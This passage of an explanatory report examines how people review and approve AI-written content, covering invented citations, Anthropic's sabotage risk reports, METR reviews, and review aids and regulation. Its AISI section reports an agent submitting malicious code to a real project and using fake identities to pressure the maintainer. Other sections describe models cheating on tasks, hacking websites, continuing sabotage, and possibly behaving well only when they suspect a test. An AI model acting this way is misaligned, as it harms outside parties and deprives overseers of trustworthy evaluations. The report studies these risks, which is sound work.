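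Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential for action distortion at about 1 in 6,000 conversations, or roughly 250 of the 1.5 million. This rate doesn't measure actual harm. Someone who asks Claude to write every message they send for a month could fall into the severe category and still be happy with all of them. One badly judged letter to an employer could do lasting damage but fall well short of that category because the user asked for help only once.

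The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted a message. They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations (about 270), or roughly 2% of those with moderate or severe potential. In about 50 cases, people had messaged romantic interests, former partners or relatives with text that Claude had written or coached. Many said they regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me," and others said they should have trusted their intuition.

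Sharma and colleagues think the 0.018% is probably too low, because it includes only people who said something in the same conversation. It misses anyone who regretted a message the following week or never understood why a friend had stopped replying. But regret doesn't prove that the AI's wording was at fault, since a person whose declaration of love gets a cold answer may blame the text when no text would have worked.

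The classifications are also rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels. A system that rated every case "mild" would be within one level whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

Anthropic also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Users choose which conversations to rate, so this is weak evidence about users in general, but it fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that writers preferred AI paragraphs that misrepresented them. People approve a message based on how it reads before they send it, so their approval is weak evidence of how they will feel after they get a reply.

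### Invented cases in a court order

In the United States, the winning side's lawyer often drafts the order that a judge then signs. The lawyer and the judge can therefore each approve the text of a court order.

In a Georgia divorce case, the wife asked a trial court to reopen the case, and the court refused in an order that relied on two court decisions that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, according to its text, and the judge had signed it. The wife pointed out the invented decisions when she appealed. The lawyer didn't address them in the brief responding to her appeal, and 11 of the brief's 15 citations were either invented or didn't support the points they were cited for.

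In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order that cited false cases, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that AI had made up the citations, but made no finding about how they had got into the order.

Anyone with access to a legal database could have found in a few minutes that the cases didn't exist. The lawyer had a professional duty to check, and the judge could have asked a clerk to do it. Each may have assumed that someone else had checked. The person who did check had the most to lose from the order, as the checking model would predict. She also had a right of appeal, which readers of a misleading email or report don't usually have.

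### A consultancy's report and a football match

The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The work cost about A$440,000. Deloitte approved the report for delivery, and the department accepted it and published it on its website in 2025.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a book that his colleague had never written. He told the Associated Press that he had known at once that something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and its subject was outside her field. The report contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI system. The department that commissioned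 the report said that its substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

That may be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if a reference cited for it is wrong. But readers rely on references to judge whether the recommendations are sound, so this would be a weak defence of the original references.

West Midlands Police supported a ban on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham, England, in November 2025. Its intelligence material mentioned an earlier match that had never taken place, and this false statement helped to justify the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable repeatedly told Parliament that the force hadn't used AI, then acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the match.

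Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that an urgent review by the police inspectorate concluded the force had tended to look for evidence supporting a view it already held. A reviewer is less likely to check an invented match that fits their opinion than one that contradicts it. In August 2026, the IOPC (2026), which investigates complaints against the police, said it was examining the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The invented match was only part of the case for the ban, so nobody can say whether the decision would have been different without it.

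### Faults that nobody noticed

Each of these reports or orders mentioned something that didn't exist, such as a court case, a book or a match, or placed someone where they hadn't been. A reader who knows the field may spot such an error immediately, and nobody can dispute it once someone points it out.

We learn much more from public incidents about invented references than about the faults that the experiments found hardest to catch, because omissions and slant seldom lead to scandals or refunds. If Deloitte's report had cited a real book for a claim that the book doesn't make, Rudge would have had to open the book to find out. He could have caught the omission of a study with contrary findings only if he knew about the study and noticed that it was missing.

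We also can't work out how common any fault is from the known incidents, because we don't know what share of cases is noticed and publicised. If readers publicise one in ten invented references, twenty known cases imply about 200 in all. If they publicise one in a thousand, the same twenty imply about 20,000. The list of incidents also omits AI-written reports that were accurate, and it offers no comparison with reports by people who cited books they hadn't read.

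A random audit of approved reports could show how common invented references are, including those no reader had noticed. It would be much less likely to show whether any were deliberate. In the Georgia case, even the use of AI was only suspected.

### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026, investigators had much better records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the models' usual safeguards to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI had also deliberately given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

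The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, describes 19 occasions across 122 test runs when agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to Out-Law, the agent also created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The institute found out when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from a test system. It stopped the related tests and says it knows of no harm to anyone outside the institute.

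The agent in this test could send messages and submit code without asking anyone at the institute, so the only approval it needed was the maintainer's, and the maintainer refused. We can't estimate a miss rate from one refusal, and maintainers are probably more suspicious of a stranger's code than of a contribution from someone like Jia Tan, who had been useful for two years. But in this case the model tried to influence the person who would decide, as well as producing the content. None of the experiments with planted errors tested reviewers under that kind of pressure.

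The test also gives better evidence than any other case here about whether a harmful submission was deliberate. The institute could read a record of the agent's activity, and the agent created fake identities, which doesn't happen through a mistake like misreading a price list. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The institute had asked it to attack something, though not this project. The incident also isn't evidence that the agent had long-term aims of its own, since it was working on a task people had given it.

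## Risk assessments: could approved content lead to catastrophe?

The harms described so far have been limited, such as the loss of a month's rent or a false citation in a divorce case. Some AI developers also assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Several of the routes to catastrophe it considers involve people accepting a model's research, code, data or advice.

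### How a risk report makes its case

A risk report is a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first one, a pilot about Claude Opus 4, as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012, co-wrote the pilot. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

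Both reports are about sabotage, in which an AI system uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might produce a misleading research result that leads people to trust a safeguard that doesn't work.

The argument for low risk draws on the model's abilities, its tendencies and the safeguards. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also argued that the model couldn't reliably hide what it was doing and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

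The Opus 4.6 report puts more weight on the model's tendencies. Anthropic had seen no warning signs of dangerous goals in similar earlier models, and its tests of Opus 4.6 found none either. It thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It also thought the model's limited ability to carry out long plans, or to reason without writing down its steps, would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing safeguards.

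Anthropic reasons that it would withdraw or modify a model after detecting a handful of unmistakable attempts at sabotage, so a model attempting sabotage would have to avoid obvious mistakes nearly every time. If models became much better at avoiding such mistakes, the same monitoring would provide less protection.

Anthropic also takes human review into account. It would consider serious harm "very unlikely" if models were unreliable at complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight.

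Anthropic rated the overall risk from both models as very low but not negligible. It gave no probability in the pilot because it didn't think people understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a number.

### From accepted content to large harm

The pilot describes nine pathways to catastrophe, and the Opus 4.6 report describes eight. In some, a model acts directly, for example by copying itself to an outside server. Five could happen through content that people accept, and two of those involve safety research.

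A model helping researchers develop a safeguard could deliberately write poor code, suggest unpromising experiments or draw false conclusions across thousands of small tasks. If the researchers accepted this work, they might finish the safeguard too late or trust one that doesn't work, and a later model could then cause harm that a good safeguard would have prevented. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely mainly because it found no sign of goals that would lead a model to do it often. It also said that people frequently took part in and reviewed every critical part of the research. In 2025, Anthropic thought deliberate poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. In 2026, it changed "triple" to "quadruple" and downgraded human involvement from a moderate reason for reassurance to a weak one.

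A model could instead tamper with a few important experiments to make them give wrong answers. This would be harder, because Anthropic's researchers try not to rely heavily on any one result and investigate a finding further as more comes to depend on it. Someone who looked directly at the tampering would also probably recognise it. But Anthropic expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, the parts of research most like an ordinary written report.

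A reviewer could approve a code change containing a hidden security weakness, which a later misaligned model could use to get into the company's systems. Anthropic thinks that planting a weakness that later models could find, but its staff couldn't, would take a lot of strategic skill or many attempts. Security-related code also gets more consistent review than early research code, and ordinary protections such as limits on network traffic would still apply if reviewers missed the weakness.

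Developers also use models to write and edit training data for later models. If they accept data that a misaligned model has tampered with, its successor could acquire goals that nobody intended. Anthropic is again reassured mainly because it has seen no sign that its models have such aims. One conversation couldn't produce enough data, so the model would have to act on the same aim repeatedly. The successor would also face new and probably better tests. The company automatically filters much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly check samples. Training data can pass traits from one model to another even when readers notice nothing in the text, but Anthropic doesn't expect this to cause acute harm, because ordinary data would probably outweigh its effect.

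The last pathway is advice inside governments. A model that briefs officials could choose information and options that lead them towards decisions that serve its own aims. Even if each briefing were accurate, a consistent slant across many could cause harm. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its models show no consistent aims of that kind and because governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously. Developers have tested how well models can steer human decisions, but Anthropic had only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether its models' tendencies would change in government work. It also downgraded governments' caution as a reason for reassurance from strong in the pilot to moderate, and monitoring from moderate to weak.

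These are the 2026 ratings for the five pathways:

| What people accept | Bad outputs needed | Difficulty | Reassurance from the model's tendencies | Reassurance from monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor safety research across many tasks | Many | Low | Strong | Weak |
| A few falsified experiments | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code with a hidden weakness | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
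| Training data for later models | Some | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Slanted advice to governments | Many | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Monitoring is least reassuring for the two pathways that require the most bad outputs. In both, each output could pass for ordinary work, so an approver would have little to notice. The case for low risk then rests mostly on the claim that the model isn't inclined to pursue either pathway, and the reliability of that claim depends on the quality of the tests used to support it.

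### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed both reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. Its main doubt was whether misaligned reasoning would always show up in what Opus 4 wrote. The reviewers thought it possible in theory, though unlikely, that the model could do a good deal of simple misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the tests.

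METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, again supported the overall rating but was more critical of the reasoning. METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low for poor safety research, training data and government advice. Anthropic relied most on the model's tendencies for these three pathways, and METR thought the tests of those tendencies weren't sensitive enough. METR had its own evidence of misbehavior by Opus 4.6, which cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. Cheating on a task is very different from sabotage, but it made METR suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other problems.

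METR also found little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company reported that none thought so, but five had originally said it was likely or already possible and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

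METR was more confident in the low rating because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence against dramatic failures but much weaker evidence against gradual ones, because slightly worse research or slanted advice might cause no visible incident for years.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic found no dangerous coherent goals in the model, but did find that it took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model was so much more capable than its predecessors that Anthropic gave less weight than before to their good record.

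Anthropic's next company-wide report, published in August, covered models up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's individual claims still pointed to very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic's main claim was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and it acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

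Mowshowitz agreed that "low" was the right rating but doubted that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times, and the company found out only through a large retrospective review. He also objected that the August report leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, which the February reports had included. This omission is serious for approved content because nearly all the faults researchers have measured in it are accidental. A developer that accepts a wrong result about a safeguard may trust the safeguard too much, whether or not the error was deliberate.

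METR checked the August report in two reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. In the spring, by contrast, METR had asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could veto publication both times.

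The other review covered a different danger, that AI will speed up research faster than people can manage. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic didn't adequately support its February rating for this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

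According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusion.

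Faster research weakens one of the conditions that the earlier ratings depended on. Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its Opus 4.6 assessment. One was that models did nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety or security research, and no expert routinely reviewed it closely enough to catch serious problems. This could happen even if people approved every result, if each of them had too much to read. Another was credible evidence that a major government using Claude relied on any language model heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions.

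In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low as well.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

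Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test scenarios, and the model behaves well in all of them but suspects nothing in only 40. If suspecting a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model might be behaving well because it suspects a test, only the 40 scenarios show how it behaves when it doesn't. With 40 clean results, the developer can be 95% confident only that the misbehaviour rate is below about 7%. Even that is optimistic, because the 40 aren't a random sample. The model may have suspected nothing because they were dull scenarios that gave it no reason to misbehave.

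Some of the results counted in the 96% figure may still be useful, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. If it is just as suspicious during real work, its good behaviour may also carry over. But developers can't easily tell these cases from ones where the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that this will get harder, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they know they are being tested.

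Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence of risk, even if the model thinks nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project. In simulated replays, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model that too readily believes it is in a test can therefore do real damage.

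These doubts also apply to the most direct evidence about sabotaged research. AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research unprompted. It also gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7's result is encouraging if the model would behave the same way in a real laboratory, but AISI cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested.

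### Many small effects or one large one

Approved content could cause a catastrophe only if people accepted a great many harmful outputs or one with enormous consequences. A single approved forecast of a bank run could do a lot of damage by causing the run it predicts, but few documents have that much influence, and several people usually read the ones that do.

If causing a catastrophe takes many harmful outputs, a model has many chances of being caught. Suppose one output in a thousand contains deliberate sabotage, and people or monitoring systems recognise only 1% of those cases, a far worse miss rate than the physicians had with faulty drafts. Over a million outputs, they would still recognise about ten cases, and the chance of recognising none would be less than 1 in 20,000. This is why Anthropic can consider imperfect monitoring useful.

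But the calculation works only if someone can recognise the sabotage. A weak hypothesis or a favourable choice of words looks like ordinary work, so people could recognise almost none of the sabotage as deliberate, and having a million outputs to check wouldn't help much. The developer would also have accepted about 990 cases of sabotage by the time it had recognised ten. Anthropic expects that it could reverse most of the harm from a few falsified experiments if it caught them reasonably quickly, but a government may not be able to reverse a decision at all.

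Small effects also add up when a model is widely used, in a way that human errors usually don't. Suppose a thousand advisers each write a memo about a policy, and each memo randomly leans one point for or against it on a 100-point scale. The leanings mostly cancel out, leaving an average lean of around 0.03 points. If one model drafts all the memos and always leans one point in favour, the average lean is one point. Asking another copy of the same model to check the memos probably wouldn't help. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, partly because a single system might miss something important.

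Shared tendencies also help the developer. Discovering bias in one copy of a model is evidence about every other copy, and the developer can withdraw or retrain them all. An organisation that discovers bias in one of its 1,000 human advisers learns much less about the rest.

A one-point lean would change only decisions that were already close, and most of those would have nothing to do with catastrophe. Safety research is more worrying because its errors can weaken the checks meant to catch later errors. Anthropic describes how slightly misrepresented results could compound until the company placed unwarranted trust in a safeguard. If that trust led the company to give the next model more access and less review, that model's errors would also be harder to catch.

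## What has been tried to strengthen review

The case for low risk depends partly on somebody recognising bad work, which human reviewers often fail to do. One remedy is to have another AI system check each draft first. The classifier that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Claude Code checks commands before they run, but it only has to decide whether each one is safe, while the reviewer of a report has to look for anything that might be wrong with it.

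### AI reviewers and missing text

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors in each. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to unsupported claims about causes. Models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

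The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper was missing its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether they had tried several analyses and published the one that worked. If the 11 set-ups that Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error getting past them all would have been less than 2%. Seven did, so adding more systems of the same kind would probably not have found the missing text.

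Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could be the main drawback of AI review. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and at most about seven per paper matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been right, since the original papers had their own faults. The AI review cost 30 cents a paper, but an author who spent two minutes on each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper. A busy author might start dismissing comments without reading them, much as programmers approve permission prompts.

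The benchmark also has weak points. An AI model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The planted errors may not resemble those in real papers. The systems dated from March to June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### Reviewing instructions for AI agents

Many software projects contain instruction files that tell coding agents what commands to run and what to leave alone. The files are ordinary prose, but agents act on them, so one wrong sentence can affect all of an agent's later work. Automated tests can't show whether a sentence in these files is true or necessary.

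Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these instruction files in popular projects. Nearly 72% got no substantive review of the instructions. The instructions were often a small part of a larger change, and reviewers commented only on the code.

When people and AI systems did comment on the instructions, they raised different problems:

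| Problem raised | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule or file shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, grammar or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers comment on spelling because nobody has asked them for more. They gave three coding agents the full projects and asked them to review 446 of the pull requests. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 problems that human reviewers had raised, and the three together raised 6.9%.

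Yang and colleagues' test doesn't fully support their conclusion that AI reviewers are blind to problems that take human judgement, because the agents also missed nearly all of the formatting problems that people had raised. The best agent did slightly better on missing content, where it raised 27 of 648 problems, than on formatting, where it raised 2 of 76. Some of the agents' reviews barely mentioned the instructions. The scoring also gave no credit for valid problems that the human reviewers hadn't raised. A second human reviewer might have repeated only a small part of what the first one said, just as clinicians answering the same patient wrote quite different replies. But authors had acted on 71% of the problems that all three agents missed, so most of these weren't trivial.

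AI reviewers do better on code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of known problems and another in which the best found over 70%. Estimates of false alarms vary even more. In one benchmark, only about 5% of comments were correct when tools tried to catch as much as possible, so a programmer would read about 20 comments to find one real problem. About 75% of the comments from one company's own tool were correct.

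### Making a draft easier to check

A reviewer can find more faults in the same time if the evidence is easier to reach. An ordinary citation helps only a little because it refers to a whole paper, as *SemanticCite* (2025) points out. The reviewer has to find the paper, search it for the relevant passage and then return to the draft.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool that uses AI to extract data from scientific papers into a table, which an expert then checks. SCILIRE compares each entry with the source and shows how closely the text matches. It can also show the three most relevant paragraphs, with matching words in bold.

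This should help experts catch substantive faults that they can check against the source, such as an invented figure. It should help less when the figure is real but in the wrong place. If an AI system copies Supplier B's price into Supplier A's row, the price will still match the source, so the expert has to read the paragraph to see which supplier the price belongs to.

The emissions experiment is the best evidence on showing reviewers the source alongside the text. Most online workers accepted figures that broke a reporting rule, even with the source table on the same screen. But none of them had to find the table themselves, so the experiment can't show how much the layout helped.

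Another common aid is to explain the AI system's output to the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research in which such explanations often failed to reduce automation bias. An explanation gives the reviewer more text to read, and if the system that made a mistake also writes the explanation, it may repeat the mistake.

When an AI system edits an existing document, highlighting the changes helps the reviewer see what it altered or deleted. But 67% of the pull requests that Yang and colleagues studied only added instructions, so reviewers had no older wording to compare them with. Highlighting also doesn't reveal information that was missing from the original.

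Some tools make reviewers complete a step before they can approve anything. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* lists filling in the blanks and signing off as required steps for police officers. The blanks may help officers add details that nobody said aloud, if officers don't just delete the blanks. But extra steps can discourage people from reporting faults, as having to type corrections seems to have done in the emissions experiment.

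### Labelling a draft as unfinished

Atlassian, a workplace collaboration software company, tested whether a tidy appearance makes faults harder to spot. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It described a self-help website but no way to get employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests.

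Some workers saw rough notes and others saw an AI-polished version. Those who saw the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, even though they spent 62% longer on the review. Under the checking model, more time should mean more faults found, but these workers seem to have spent the extra time getting through the prose.

A third group saw the polished version marked "Status: Early Draft", with a request for feedback. According to Atlassian, this removed almost all of the effect of the polish. In this group, 21% of workers thought the proposal was nearly final, compared with 37% of those who saw the polished version without the label. The group was also as willing to criticise the proposal as the workers who saw the rough notes.

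This result is one of the few signs that a simple measure can help people notice an omission. But the label and the request came together, so either could have made the difference. Atlassian also reported the effect on flaws only as relative changes, so "22% less likely" could mean a drop from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. The company has a commercial interest in how teams share documents, and an independent group would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on it.

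The "early draft" label may have worked because it changed what people thought their task was. Warnings that a writing assistant was biased gave people no new task and had little effect. Approval usually comes last, when the draft is supposed to be finished, so an organisation can't honestly use the label then. It could ask for criticism earlier, while the label is still true.

### Planted errors in everyday use

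An organisation can also plant errors in its own daily work. According to the ACLU (2024), a police department can set Axon's Draft One to insert silly sentences into draft reports at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who leaves such a sentence in probably hasn't read the report.

Each department decides whether to use this option, and Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, reported that some do not. The ACLU quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that the company was getting "not-great feedback" on the option.

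The squirrel is an absurd error that is obvious from the text alone, so removing it shows only that the officer read that sentence. The officer could still approve a report that names a colleague who wasn't there.

Plausible errors would be a better test. If a department planted 100 wrong names or times over a year and officers missed 30, the department could be fairly confident that its officers miss between 21% and 40% of such errors. Unlike the experiments with planted errors, this estimate would come from real work with real consequences. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might keep officers more alert.

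But a plausible planted error that an officer misses could end up in a real police report. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that were left before the report was used in court. An absurd error, such as a mention of a flying squirrel, is safer because nobody will be charged because of it.

### European rules on human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject that output, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

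Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a minimum time for review. Failed warnings about biased writing assistants suggest that awareness of bias may not be enough. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their bodies or faces, and it allows exceptions for police and border control. A second person helps only if the two tend to miss different things.

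These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, which took effect days before most of them were due to start, postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Most everyday drafting tools will probably never count as high-risk.

Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, is more relevant to ordinary text that people approve. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

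Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a text counts as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined its substance and checked its facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

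This definition excludes much of what counted as approval in the experiments. The physicians, for example, had relevant knowledge, but those who sent faulty drafts unedited may not have checked the facts. The rule does not apply to private letters, internal documents or a consultant's advice to a client, so it would cover neither the tenant's email nor the report on surgical gloves. It would probably cover a report like Deloitte's, published on a government website, if the report appeared in the EU.

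Exempting reviewed text from labelling gives publishers a reason to review it properly, but also a reason to claim they have when they haven't. Readers can't tell careful review from careless approval, because the text appears without a label in both cases.

### California keeps the first draft

California's SB 524 addresses the problem of AI-written drafts of police reports disappearing. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed it on 10 October 2025, making California the first US state to require police to disclose when they use AI to write reports.

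*California SB 524*, reproduced in AGORA, requires each police agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Such a report must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and the footage the tool worked from.

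The disclosure tells readers how the report came about. The signature adds little, because officers using Draft One already signed a similar statement.

Keeping the draft is more useful. The EFF supported the law partly because it would let judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. An auditor can also compare both versions with the footage to see which of the AI's mistakes the officer corrected and which remained. If the footage shows something important that neither version mentions, the auditor has found an omission that comparing the two texts alone would not reveal.

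The law doesn't require such an audit. But if agencies audited a random sample of reports this way, they could measure how many faults officers miss in real work, without having to plant any.

### Limiting how much reaches reviewers

If the amount of AI-written text keeps growing, better review only postpones the point at which reviewers can't keep up. Naito therefore argues that some institutions should limit how much text reaches their reviewers, and should do so without judging its content. An AI system that read the text to decide what got through could make mistakes, and people doing the same job would use up the time the limit was supposed to save. People would still judge whatever got through.

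Suppose an institution receives V submissions a year, and each takes L hours to review properly. Its reviewers have C hours available. They can do the job properly only while

V × L ≤ C

If the total work grows by a fraction g each year, and the institution starts with s times the capacity it needs, its reviewers will be overloaded after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years, provided that capacity stays the same. With four times the necessary capacity and growth of 30% a year, this takes 5.3 years. Doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% adds 4.6 years, and stopping growth altogether prevents the overload.

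Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where mistakes have serious consequences, correctness can't be checked mechanically, and almost anyone can submit something. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Naito's design, Flow-by-Flow, has three parts. The first estimates how much work a submission will cause by counting features such as pages, claims and references. It divides each count by the usual number for that field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together. A patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, while an ordinary one scores 1. An institution can also give some features more weight than others.

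The second part is a cap on reviewers' working hours, so that they never have to rush. The third requires people to give up time for submissions that are unusually large or exceed their personal allowance. In Naito's example, the applicant waits at an office that checks their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by a figure based on the score, so a multiplier of 8 means 16 hours. Naito rejects fees because rich applicants could easily pay them, and requires a separate wait for each submission because AI can produce thousands of copies at almost no cost.

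The waiting scheme has considerable drawbacks. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far away or can't afford to lose a day's pay, and a company can hire others to wait. Some legitimate applications are long because the invention is complicated. Naito offers the scheme only to show that a design could meet all the requirements, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

The benefits are uncertain too. In Naito's simulation, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. But nobody has tried the design, and the simulation used assumed growth rates. The advantage mostly disappeared if applicants learned within about six years to keep their scores down. The cap and a simple limit on submissions per person held up better, and Naito suggests that journals and private platforms try these first.

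The cap gives reviewers enough time to look, but that won't help them catch omissions they wouldn't recognise. The score could even encourage omissions, since the easiest way to lower it is to write less.

Naito excludes workplaces that control their own volume of work, such as a hospital where a fixed group of doctors uses AI for diagnosis. But an organisation can overload its reviewers, as happened at the software company where pull requests per reviewer doubled. A cap would be simple to introduce in such a workplace. If a housing officer has four hours a day to check drafts and each needs 12 minutes, the officer can approve 20. If the agent writes 60, the other 40 tenants wait for a reply.
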